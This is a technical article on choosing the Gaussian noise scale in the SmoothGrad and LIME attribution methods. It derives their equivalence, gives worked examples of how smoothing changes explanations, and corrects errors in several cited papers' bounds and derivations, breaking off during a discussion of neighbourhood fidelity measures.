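# Choosing the noise scale in Gaussian-perturbation explanations: locality against fidelity in SmoothGrad and LIME

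## What a Gaussian-perturbation explainer computes

A deep neural network computes a prediction from an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a loan application, through so many arithmetic steps that nobody can tell from the model itself why it made that prediction. Feature attribution is one response to this problem. An attribution method takes a trained model and a single input and returns a score for how much each input feature influenced the prediction. For an image classifier, the scores form a map with one value per pixel, which analysts usually view as a heatmap.

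Some attribution methods make many copies of an input, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every feature of each copy, run the model on the copies and combine the results into scores. The user has to choose the standard deviation of the noise, called the noise scale here and written σ. A larger σ spreads the copies further from the original input. Two values of σ can give different explanations of the same prediction, even if neither contains an error.

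### The gradient map and why it looks noisy

A model maps an input x to an output f(x), such as the score an image classifier assigns to the class "gazelle". The simplest attribution is the gradient ∇f(x), the list of partial derivatives of f with respect to each feature. Each entry measures how fast the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. The gradient map is this list plotted as an image. For a linear model, the gradient is the model's weights, which are the same at every input.

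For deep networks the gradient map tends to be speckled, with some bright pixels on the object and many others that seem to fall at random. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause by tracking the gradient at one pixel as they moved in a straight line from an image to a copy with very slight noise added (standard deviation 0.01). A person could not tell the two ends of the line apart, and the network classified every image along it correctly, but the partial derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a piecewise linear function, and its gradient jumps where the pieces meet.

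Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the speckle is mostly meaningless local variation, but granted that it might faithfully record how the network works. Later evidence gives the second possibility some support. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how much the corner of the ReLU was rounded off. They found that the gradient maps contained more fine-grained detail, on average, as the units approached a true ReLU. This held for the image datasets Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (at two resolutions), with ten random seeds for each. So at least part of the speckle belongs to the function that the network has learned. Averaging it away explains a smoother function, which may be what the user wants, but does not give a cleaner measurement of the original.

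A feature can matter a lot to the prediction and still have a derivative near zero, because the output has levelled off around this input. This is called saturation, and it is another reason, besides speckle, to look at more than one point.

### SmoothGrad and the smoothed function

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at x with an average of gradients at noisy copies of x:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)], with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

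The notation N(0, σ²I) means independent Gaussian noise on every feature, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The method has two settings, the noise scale σ and the number of samples n. Papers on images often give σ as a relative noise level, meaning σ divided by the range of input values. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a relative noise level of 10% is σ = 25.5.

As n grows, the average converges to its expected value, E[∇f(x + ε)]. The noise scale determines this expected value, while n only affects how close the computed map comes to it.

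That expected value has a simple description. Define the smoothed function F as the model's output averaged over the noise:

F(x; σ) = E[f(x + ε)] = ∫ f(x + ε) φ(ε) dε

where φ is the density of the Gaussian noise. Now shift x slightly. The density φ does not depend on x, so only the factor f(x + ε) changes, and the derivative can move inside the integral:

∇F(x; σ) = ∫ ∇f(x + ε) φ(ε) dε = E[∇f(x + ε)]

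The right-hand side is the expected SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad with many samples is therefore the exact gradient of F, a different function from f. (Moving the derivative inside is harmless for ordinary neural networks. It fails when f has jumps.)

The identity holds only if the average keeps the signs of the gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that averaging absolute values breaks it, so the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, positive and negative gradients cancel and the signed average is 0 for every σ, while the average of the absolute gradients is about 1.6σ. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients, also breaks the identity. Smilkov and colleagues did find that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet photographs. Taking the absolute value after averaging changes only the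 display, but taking it before averaging computes a different quantity, so it is worth checking which of these an "absolute" option in code does.

### LIME and C-LIME

LIME gets its scores without using gradients at all. It generates perturbed inputs around x, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model g to those outputs. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In the notation of Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, LIME chooses the g that minimises

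(1/n) · Σᵢ π(x, aᵢ) · [f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ)]² + Ω(g)

Here a₁, …, aₙ are the perturbed inputs, and π(x, aᵢ) is the weight of aᵢ, which falls with distance from x at a rate the user sets through the kernel width. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the use of many features. By default, the LIME software also sorts continuous features into bins before the fit, a step this formula omits.

These extras make LIME hard to compare with SmoothGrad, so Agarwal and colleagues defined a stripped-down version for continuous features, C-LIME. It draws the perturbed inputs from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ centred on x, gives each the same weight, drops the penalty and the bins, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares:

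C-LIME(x) = the weights w that, together with an intercept b, minimise (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(aᵢ) − wᵀaᵢ − b]²

C-LIME weights its samples equally, on the grounds that a Gaussian already puts more of them near x. Its settings are again σ and n. Unlike SmoothGrad, it needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model the analyst can query but not differentiate.

### Why the two methods agree

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same expected output when they use the same Gaussian noise. For noise of scale σ, the score of feature i is

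cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where aᵢ now stands for the i-th feature of a random noisy copy a. The covariance measures how strongly the model's output and feature i rise and fall together across the noisy copies. The proof derives this expression twice, once for each method.

C-LIME fits the line b + wᵀε, measured from x, to f at the perturbed points a = x + ε by minimising the expected squared error E[(b + wᵀε − f(x + ε))²].

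1. Set the derivative with respect to b to zero. The noise has mean zero, so wᵀε averages out, and b = E[f(x + ε)]. The fitted line passes through the smoothed function F at x, which in general is not the model's actual output there.
2. Set the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero. This gives E[εᵢ · (b + wᵀε − f(x + ε))] = 0.
3. Simplify. The b term vanishes because E[εᵢ] = 0. The noise on different features is independent, so the only part of wᵀε that survives is wᵢ · E[εᵢ²] = wᵢσ². What remains is wᵢσ² = E[εᵢ · f(x + ε)].
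4. Since εᵢ has mean zero, E[εᵢ · f(x + ε)] is the covariance of feature i with the output. Divide by σ².

For SmoothGrad the tool is Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian averages that amounts to integration by parts. With a single feature, the density satisfies φ′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) · φ(ε). Then

E[f′(x + ε)] = ∫ f′(x + ε) φ(ε) dε = −∫ f(x + ε) φ′(ε) dε = (1/σ²) · ∫ ε f(x + ε) φ(ε) dε = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ²

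The boundary terms are zero because the Gaussian density shrinks much faster than f can grow in any ordinary model. With several features, the same calculation, applied one coordinate at a time, gives the same covariance divided by σ².

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, interpret the agreement by treating both methods as linear approximations to the model over the same cloud of points. C-LIME finds the linear function whose outputs best match the model's outputs, while SmoothGrad finds the one whose slope best matches the model's gradients, since the mean of a set of gradients is the single vector with the smallest average squared distance to them. As σ shrinks to zero, the cloud closes in on x and SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient. *GLIME* (2023), which generalises LIME, contains the same equivalence and limit.

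Matching outputs and matching slopes give the same line here because the noise is Gaussian. Changing the noise distribution in either tool usually breaks this equivalence. For example, if the noise were uniform between −h and h, then for f(x) = x³ at x = 0 the average gradient would be h², while the least-squares slope would be 0.6h².

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the result on one simulated dataset and two real ones (company bankruptcies and online purchases). They explained small neural networks with both methods at σ = 1 and measured the distance between the two explanations, which shrank as the number of samples rose and was already small at about 100. They had rescaled the features of the real datasets to a standard deviation of 1, so the explanations agreed even over a neighbourhood as wide as the typical spread of the data.

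### A worked example: f(x) = x³

The cube is about the simplest function for which the noise scale matters. Its gradient is 3x².

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies. Expanding the square gives

E[3(x + ε)²] = 3x² + 6x · E[ε] + 3 · E[ε²] = 3x² + 3σ²

C-LIME needs the covariance of ε with (x + ε)³. The odd powers of ε average to zero, E[ε²] = σ² and E[ε⁴] = 3σ⁴, so

E[ε · (x + ε)³] / σ² = (3x²σ² + 3σ⁴) / σ² = 3x² + 3σ²

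Differentiating the smoothed function, F(x; σ) = x³ + 3σ²x, is a third way to get the same answer, 3x² + 3σ².

At x = 0 the plain gradient is 0, because the cube is flat there. Both methods return 0.03 with σ = 0.1, 3 with σ = 1, and 12 with σ = 2. Each value is the correct slope of the best-fitting line through the cube over a particular neighbourhood, not a bad estimate of 0, and the cube does rise steeply once the neighbourhood is wide. Drawing more samples would estimate 3σ² more precisely but would not remove it.

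The extra term can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose we add a second feature, so that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁³ + 2x₂, and explain f at x₁ = 0. The second feature scores 2 at every σ, while the first scores 3σ², so the first ranks higher only when σ is above about 0.82. A report that names the most important feature without giving σ is therefore incomplete.

### The condition that the theorem needs

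Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function f, which is too general. The version of Stein's lemma in their proof requires only that the derivative exist almost everywhere and have a finite average. A step function meets both conditions, but the conclusion does not hold for it.

Let f(x) be 1 when x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. A decision tree with one split has this form, and so does a classifier that outputs only yes or no. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, and a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly there. SmoothGrad therefore averages zeros and returns 0, whatever σ and n are. C-LIME returns a positive slope, because copies above the step have output 1 and copies below it have output 0, which makes the covariance between the feature and the output positive.

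Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) work through this example in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, which studies robot controllers trained in simulation, where contact between objects creates jumps. The smoothed step is an S-shaped curve with a positive slope everywhere. An estimate built from function values, as in C-LIME, recovers that slope. An average of gradients misses it, and the variance of the samples doesn't reveal the error, because the sampled gradients are all identical.

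The failure comes from the integration by parts. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Selection for k-means Clustering* (2018) handles a function with one jump by replacing the jump with a steep ramp and then narrowing it. As the ramp narrows, its slope grows and the chance that a sample lands on it shrinks, at rates that cancel. The ramp's contribution to the average gradient therefore stays finite and in the limit equals the height of the jump times the noise density there. A true step has no ramp for a sample to land on, so SmoothGrad misses the whole contribution.

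The theorem requires a condition slightly stronger than having no jumps. For one feature, the usual condition is absolute continuity, which guarantees that integrating the derivative recovers the function; *Fast approximations of the Jeffreys divergence between univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2021) states Stein's identity in this form. For many features, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves the SmoothGrad identity for locally Lipschitz functions, meaning that near any point the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Networks built from ReLU units satisfy this condition despite their creases, because the gradient jumps at a crease but the output does not. The networks in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, which used a smoother relative of ReLU, also satisfy it, so those experiments could not have exposed the problem.

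The theorem does not cover random forests and boosted trees, because their outputs are step functions. On these models, C-LIME still estimates the slope of the smoothed function, but SmoothGrad would return zeros if it could be run at all. The theorem does cover a network with a very steep but continuous transition, though SmoothGrad may then need very many samples to hit the steep part.

### The practical question

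Under that condition, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same σ-dependent answer with enough samples, so switching between them does not avoid the choice of σ. No single value suits every purpose. Han and colleagues prove that an explanation that fits the model well over one neighbourhood always fits badly over some other, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying the neighbourhood.

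SmoothGrad and C-LIME do not specify the noise scale σ, so anyone who uses them to explain a prediction has to choose a value. Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise levels by looking at the maps, on the grounds that there was no settled way to score a map. This leaves open which value to use and how to tell whether it is a good choice.

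## How the explanation changes as the noise scale grows

With enough samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both return the gradient of the smoothed function F(x; σ). A larger σ smooths the function more, which flattens fine detail and keeps the broad trend. As σ grows, the explanation therefore tends to move away from the gradient at the input and become more stable. Several papers prove bounds on these two effects. Some are weaker than the papers' summaries suggest, and one has the wrong constant.

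### How smoothing damps a wave

Take a single wave, f(x) = sin(ωx). The angular frequency ω sets how fast it oscillates, and its wavelength is 2π/ω. At a noisy copy of x the output is

sin(ω(x + ε)) = sin(ωx) · cos(ωε) + cos(ωx) · sin(ωε)

The sin(ωε) term averages to zero, because ε is as likely to be negative as positive. For Gaussian noise, cos(ωε) averages to exp(−σ²ω²/2). So

F(x; σ) = exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωx)

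The wave keeps its frequency and position, but its height and slope shrink by the same factor. A wide class of functions can be written as sums of waves using Fourier analysis. Averaging acts on each term of a sum separately, so each wave shrinks as it would on its own.

The factor depends only on the product σω, and so on the ratio of σ to the wavelength. When σ is a tenth of the wavelength, 82% of the wave's height remains. At a fifth, 45% remains, and at a half, less than 1%.

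The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x) is a straight line plus a ripple with a wavelength of about 0.31. Its plain gradient is 1 + 2cos(20x), and its smoothed gradient is 1 + 2exp(−200σ²) · cos(20x).

| σ | Share of the ripple left | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 2.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

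The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.1, yet it supplies two thirds of the slope at x = 0. Half a wavelength away, at x = 0.157, it makes the slope −1, and the score there changes from negative to positive as σ rises past about 0.06. At this x, −1 is the right score for predicting the effect of raising the feature by 0.001, but +1 is much better for predicting the effect of raising it by 1.

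With many features, a wave has a frequency in each of them, as in sin(k₁x₁ + … + k_d·x_d), and the factor becomes exp(−σ²(k₁² + … + k_d²)/2). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. A wave with frequency 0.1 in all of them loses half its height at σ ≈ 0.03, while one with frequency 0.1 in a single value loses half only at σ ≈ 12. A noise scale that is negligible for one pixel can therefore erase a response that depends on many pixels changing together.

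### The cost: distance from the gradient at the input

For small σ, a Taylor expansion gives the error of the smoothed gradient as an estimate of the plain one. With a single feature,

E[f′(x + ε)] = f′(x) + f″(x) · E[ε] + ½ f‴(x) · E[ε²] + … = f′(x) + (σ²/2) · f‴(x) + …

The second derivative drops out because the noise has mean zero. The leading error is of order σ², so halving a small σ cuts the error to about a quarter. For the cube, f‴ = 6 and the formula gives 3σ², which is the exact error. For the rippled line at x = 0, f‴ = −800, so the formula predicts an error of −0.04 at σ = 0.01, which is right, and −4 at σ = 0.1, where the true error is −1.73. The expansion is reliable only when σ is well below the wavelength of the ripples.

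Noise on one feature can also shift the score of another. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², the first feature has gradient x₂² and SmoothGrad score x₂² + σ². The extra σ² comes from the noise on x₂. In general, the leading error for feature i is σ²/2 times the sum, over all features j, of ∂³f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ². With thousands of interacting features, this sum can make the error large even when σ is small.

A cruder bound covers every σ. Suppose the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant β, meaning that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. Then

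‖E[∇f(x + ε)] − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ E‖∇f(x + ε) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ β · E‖ε‖ ≤ βσ√d

where d is the number of features. The last step holds because the squared length of the noise averages σ²d, and an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. The bound ignores the cancellation between copies on opposite sides of x, so it is linear in σ where the true error starts out quadratic. It also keeps growing when the true error has stopped. For the rippled line β = 40, so at σ = 0.2 the bound is 8 and the actual error at x = 0 is 2.

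Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove a bound of this kind for neural networks. Their Proposition 7 shows that the error is at most Λσ√d, where Λ comes from upper limits on the norms (sizes) of the network's weight matrices. They describe the error as growing in proportion to σ, but they prove this only for its upper limit.

The proof also relies on a condition the paper doesn't state, that the slope of the activation function changes gradually. This excludes ReLU, and for ReLU networks the conclusion is false. For example, two ReLU units can compute f(x) = |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and Proposition 7 would then cap the error at about 2.8σ for every input. Just to the right of zero the gradient is 1, but nearly half the noisy copies are negative, where the gradient is −1. The smoothed gradient there is therefore close to 0, and the error is close to 1 however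 small σ is.

The same function shows how smoothing error arises in ReLU networks generally. At x = 1 the third derivative of |x| is zero, so the Taylor formula predicts no error. The true derivative there is 1, but the SmoothGrad score is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The score is 0.9999 at σ = 0.25, 0.68 at σ = 1 and 0.20 at σ = 4. All of the error comes from noisy copies of the input that cross the crease, so σ must be small relative to the distance to the nearest creases where the gradient changes appreciably.

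The error at a single input can shrink as σ grows. For example, the function sin(20x)/20 − sin(2x)/2 has gradient cos(20x) − cos(2x), which is 0 at x = 0. At σ = 0.2, smoothing has removed the fast wave but not the slow one, so the score is −0.92. At σ = 2, it has removed both, and the score returns to 0. An explanation that matches the gradient at one input may therefore describe a wide neighbourhood. The average error over many inputs is much less likely to shrink, because each wave loses more height as σ grows. Ye and Farnia found that the average error rose steadily with σ on two image datasets.

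### The gain: stability when the input moves

Input stability means that the explanation changes little when the input moves slightly. Agarwal and colleagues give a guarantee of it in their Theorem 2. If the gradient of f is never longer than M, the explanations that SmoothGrad and C-LIME produce in expectation at two inputs x and x′ differ by at most L · ‖x − x′‖, with

L = M/(2σ)

The guarantee improves as σ grows and does not depend on the number of features. The 1/σ rate is correct, but the constant is too small. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient is 1 or −1, so M = 1. The expected SmoothGrad score is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, and its slope at x = 0 is √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. With σ = 1, moving the input from 0 to 0.1 changes the score by 0.080, but the theorem's upper bound on the change is 0.050.

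The slip is in Lemma 5 of the paper's appendix. Write p and q for the densities of the noisy copies around x and x′. The two explanations differ by the integral of ∇f · (p − q), whose length is at most M · ∫|p − q|. The lemma labels ∫|p − q| as the total variation distance between p and q, and then applies Pinsker's inequality:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. In this form of the inequality, the total variation distance is half of ∫|p − q|, so the proof loses a factor of 2. For two Gaussians with the same σ, KL is ‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²), which leads to the printed M/(2σ). Restoring the factor gives M/σ.

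Pinsker's inequality is not tight here, and for two Gaussians the integral has an exact value. With r = ‖x − x′‖,

∫|p − q| = 4Φ(r/(2σ)) − 2 ≤ √(2/π) · r/σ

The corrected constant is L = √(2/π) · M/σ ≈ 0.80M/σ. The function |x| attains it at zero, so no smaller constant works for every f. A lemma in Ye and Farnia's appendix gives the slightly looser M/σ by applying Stein's lemma and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The corrected constant is 60% larger than the printed one, so any explanation certified with the printed constant needs the larger value. Doubling σ still halves the worst case.

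For many functions, the smoothed gradient changes far more slowly than the worst-case bound L allows. For the rippled line, M = 3, so the corrected L is about 12 at σ = 0.2. The smoothed gradient of that function changes at a rate of at most 0.013, because smoothing damps the ripple exponentially fast as σ grows. With a crease like the one in |x|, the maximum rate of change falls only as 1/σ.

Functions with unbounded gradients have no such guarantee. The cube's score, 3x² + 3σ², changes with x at a rate of 6x regardless of σ, so more noise does not make it more stable. Step functions need a separate calculation because their gradient is zero almost everywhere, and setting M = 0 would wrongly imply that the C-LIME score never changes. For a tree with one split, the C-LIME score is the height of the Gaussian density at the split. It changes with x at a rate of up to 0.24/σ², so doubling σ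 cuts the maximum rate to a quarter.

Agarwal and colleagues tested input stability by drawing ten neighbours of each test input, with standard deviation 0.1 per feature, and recording the largest distance between the input's explanation and a neighbour's. With explanations at σ = 1, the average of these distances approached zero on all three datasets as the number of samples grew. On the bankruptcy data they also compared variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found that smaller variances required fewer samples for the distances to shrink. This need not contradict the theorem, which concerns expected explanations, because the measured distances also include sampling error, which would separate even two runs on the same input.

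High stability also makes the explanation less specific to the input, a drawback the theorem does not show. When the gradient is bounded and σ is very large, L is close to zero, so all inputs within a fixed region get nearly the same explanation. For the rippled line at σ = 0.2, the score is 1 everywhere, so it reflects only the overall trend.

### The gain: stability when the model changes

Retraining stability means that the explanation changes little when someone retrains the model on other data from the same source. Ye and Farnia consider two training sets of N examples that differ in one example, and bound how much the explanations can differ between networks trained on each. Both networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from one randomly chosen example at a time. Step t has size at most c/t for some constant c.

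Their Theorem 6 bounds this difference for SmoothGrad by taking the bound for the plain gradient and multiplying it by a factor that depends on σ as

(1/σ)^(1/(β_w·c + 1))

Here β_w is a smoothness constant of the training loss that limits how fast the loss gradient changes as the weights change. The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the βσ√d bound above. The paper's introduction summarizes the result as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but with β_w·c = 1, doubling σ lowers the bound by 29%, not by half. With β_w·c = 9, doubling σ lowers the bound by 7%, and halving the bound would take a σ about 1,000 times larger.

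Values like 9 are plausible. Ye and Farnia give an upper limit on β_w that rises steeply with depth and with the size of the weights and inputs. For a three-layer network whose weight matrices and inputs all have norm at most 1, the limit is already 90. With β_w at that limit, c = 0.1 gives β_w·c = 9.

The small exponent comes from the way the proof splits the training run at some step t₀:

1. The chance that training uses the differing example before step t₀ is at most t₀/N. For this case the proof assumes that the two explanations differ as much as their sizes permit. Smoothing does not improve the paper's limit on their sizes.
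2. Otherwise the two runs are identical up to t₀, and only then do the weights drift apart. The explanations differ by at most a constant times the distance between the weights. With smoothing, this constant is proportional to 1/σ.
3. The proof picks the t₀ that balances the two cases. The 1/σ from the second case then enters the final bound only through the power 1/(β_w·c + 1).

If the training loss were convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights, the proof would not need the first case, and the bound would fall as 1/σ. A lemma in the appendix covers the convex case, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights.

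The bound is also uninformative at small σ. The multiplier is below 1 only when σ is large enough, although Ye and Farnia describe it as a constant smaller than 1. In the three-layer example, the threshold is σ = 0.5, a relative noise level of 25% for pixels scaled from −1 to 1. Below this threshold, the theorem gives SmoothGrad a worse guarantee than the plain gradient, even though SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients.

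Smoothing still helped in Ye and Farnia's experiments, where explanations from separately trained networks became more similar as σ grew. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which this should happen. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) describe a plausible mechanism in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, drawing on earlier work by Rahaman and colleagues on how networks learn. Networks fit the low-frequency parts of a function early in training and keep them stable, while the high-frequency parts are learned late and change easily. If so, two training runs should differ mainly in the high-frequency parts, which the noise removes.

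### SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter

Mehrpanah and colleagues use the same frequency picture to explain why maps at different noise scales look so different. Taking the gradient of sin(ωx) gives ω · cos(ωx), so it multiplies the height of a wave by ω and amplifies the fast waves. The noise then multiplies it by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which removes the fast waves. The two steps together give each wave the weight

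ω · exp(−σ²ω²/2)

This weight is small for slow waves and very fast ones, and largest at ω = 1/σ, as in a band-pass filter. At σ = 0.05, three waves of equal height with frequencies 5, 20 and 80 get weights of about 4.8, 12 and 0.03. Changing σ changes which frequencies get the most weight, and the paper warns that a map made at a single σ may therefore mislead.

Later papers have taken up this reading. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, states that SmoothGrad suppresses both high and low frequencies. That is accurate relative to the model's output, but the two losses have different causes. Taking a gradient weakens the low frequencies, so the plain gradient has that loss too. Relative to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad is a low-pass filter. Raising σ never amplifies the low frequencies, but it increases their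 share of what is left.

"Frequency" here means how rapidly the model's output oscillates as a pixel's value changes. It does not mean fine detail in the image, though Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the two tend to occur together.

### Why squared gradients keep the ripple

Mehrpanah and colleagues extend the band-pass analysis to SmoothGrad-Squared. Their equation 3, applied to Gaussian noise and written in angular frequency ω, weights the squared height of each wave by ω² · exp(−2σ²ω²), up to a factor shared by all waves. If this were right, noise would also remove fast waves from squared gradients, and even more thoroughly.

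The rippled line is an easy test. At x = 0 and σ = 0.2 the equation's damping factor for the ripple is exp(−32), or about 10⁻¹⁴, so only the trend should remain. The square of the gradient at a noisy copy is

(1 + 2cos(20ε))² = 1 + 4cos(20ε) + 4cos²(20ε)

The middle term averages to almost zero. The last term averages to about 2, because cos² is never negative and averages to about one half. The mean squared gradient is therefore about 1 + 2 = 3.

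| σ | Mean of the squared gradients | Square of the mean gradient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.70 | 4.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 3.54 | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The mismatch remains if we drop the straight line and let the ripple fade out very far from x = 0. This modified function has an ordinary Fourier transform, unlike the original line plus endless ripple, so the lack of one doesn't explain the mismatch.

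The error is in the derivation, in Appendix A.3 of the paper. With p as the density of the noisy copies, the mean squared gradient is

∫ (∇f(a))² · p(a) da = ∫ [∇f(a) · √p(a)]² da

The mean squared gradient is the total squared size of a pointwise product, the gradient times √p at each point a. The appendix equates it with the total squared size of a *convolution*, which slides √p across the gradient and takes a weighted sum at every position. Equation 3 contains a product because the Fourier transform of a convolution is the product of the two transforms, which is not generally true for a pointwise product. The two quantities cannot be equal in general, since the mean squared gradient depends on the input x and the convolution's total runs over all inputs. Because of this mismatch, the formula gives the same value for every input when there is no noise. The appendix calls this counterintuitive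 and attributes it to the choice of origin.

Elsewhere in the appendix, Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that the network responds linearly to the noise distribution, which they concede is a strong assumption. It does not make the step valid. The average output is linear in the noise distribution for any model, and this has no bearing on the swap. If the assumption instead means that the model itself is nearly linear around x, then its gradient hardly varies there and there is no ripple to filter.

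Up to a constant, Equation 3 is the squared SmoothGrad score at noise scale √2 · σ, totaled over all inputs. The band-pass reading therefore holds when the gradients are averaged before they are squared, which is the reverse of the order SmoothGrad-Squared uses.

SmoothGrad-Squared is better described as the squared SmoothGrad score plus the VarGrad score. VarGrad scores each feature by the variance of its gradient over the noisy copies. This follows because a mean of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, an identity that *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) uses to write out VarGrad. The last column of the table gives the VarGrad score. As σ grows, the ripple's contribution shifts from the SmoothGrad part to the VarGrad part, where a wave of height A and frequency ω ends up contributing A²ω²/2, however much more noise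 is added.

Sarpong and Commey describe VarGrad as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore gives a high score both to a feature with a steady effect and to one whose effect keeps changing sign. For f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 sin(20x₁) + 1.2x₂ at x₁ = 0, with σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad scores x₁ at 0.0007 and x₂ at 1.2. SmoothGrad-Squared scores them at 2.0 and 1.44, so it ranks the oscillating feature, x₁, first.

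SmoothGrad-Squared can detect features that SmoothGrad misses. SmoothGrad depends only on the part of f that is antisymmetric around x, as Mehrpanah and colleagues point out, so it returns zero for f(x) = x² at x = 0. SmoothGrad-Squared returns 4σ² there, which shows that the feature matters.

The paper's broader warning that changing σ can reverse SmoothGrad-Squared's ranking of two pixels is correct, but its proof relies on equation 3. The proof gives the pixels waves of equal size and different frequency, and concludes that the lower-frequency pixel's score comes to exceed the other's as σ grows. With the correct averages, the higher-frequency pixel scores higher at every σ if both waves are at their steepest at the input. The ranking does reverse in the two-feature example if the coefficient 1.2 is changed to 1.5. The first feature's score then falls from 4 without noise to 2 at σ = 0.2,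 while the second's is 2.25 in both cases, and the order changes at σ ≈ 0.05. The paper's rule for picking σ also relies on equation 3, but there is no similar replacement argument for it.

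## Deciding what the explanation should be faithful to

Researchers disagree about whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful to the model. Much of the disagreement is about the word "faithful", which has at least three meanings in this literature:

- *Gradient fidelity* is closeness to the unsmoothed gradient at the input.
- *Neighbourhood fidelity* is how well the explanation, used as a linear model, predicts the model's outputs in a stated region around the input.
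- *Feature agreement* is whether the highest scores fall on features that matter to the model, either because the experimenter built the model to rely on them or because removing them changes the prediction.

Increasing σ usually lowers gradient fidelity. It typically raises neighbourhood fidelity until σ matches the size of the region, then lowers it. It can either raise or lower feature agreement, with no general rule.

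### Closeness to the unsmoothed gradient

Ye and Farnia use gradient fidelity, and define the error as the average distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. The plain gradient has zero error by definition, so the best σ is always 0. An experiment with this measure can show how fast fidelity falls as σ grows, but it can't show that smoothing helps.

The "explanation gap" that Mehrpanah and colleagues define in their work on complexity and faithfulness is related to this measure. It is the difference between the expected frequencies of the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, so it too is zero without smoothing. A map's expected frequency is ∫ ω S(ω) dω, where S(ω) is the map's power at spatial frequency ω, and it is high when the map has a lot of fine-grained detail. The gap measures lost detail but not agreement about which pixels matter, because shifting all the bright pixels to another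 part of the image would barely change the expected frequency.

The gradient is accurate for very small changes to the input but can be badly wrong for larger ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) gives an example with two features, a and b, where the output rises with only one feature at a time, alternating between them as the distance between a and b changes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b looks irrelevant. Yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide region gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts that rise. If b increases by less than 0.1, however, the output doesn't change, so the plain gradient is right and the average is wrong.

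### Prediction over a neighbourhood

An explanation from SmoothGrad or C-LIME is a list of slopes w, which predicts that the output will change by wᵀε if the features change by ε. Neighbourhood fidelity measures how good these predictions are for changes of a stated size. We take the changes to be Gaussian and independent across features, with standard deviation s. The size of the changes we want to predict, s, need not equal the noise scale σ used to compute the explanation.

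A common score is R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the model's output over the neighbourhood)

A perfect explanation has an R² of 1, one that predicts no better than a constant has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². The calculations below give every explanation its best intercept, so R² depends only on the slopes.

Yeh and colleagues propose a similar measure, which they call infidelity:

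INFD(w) = E[(Iᵀw − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input, and the user chooses its distribution. Iᵀw is the drop in output that the explanation predicts when I is subtracted from x, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. Infidelity requires the linear prediction to match the model's output at x, whereas R² as used here allows any intercept. Infidelity is also in squared units of the output, so we can't compare an infidelity of 0.25 on one model with 16 on another to decide which model has the better explanation.

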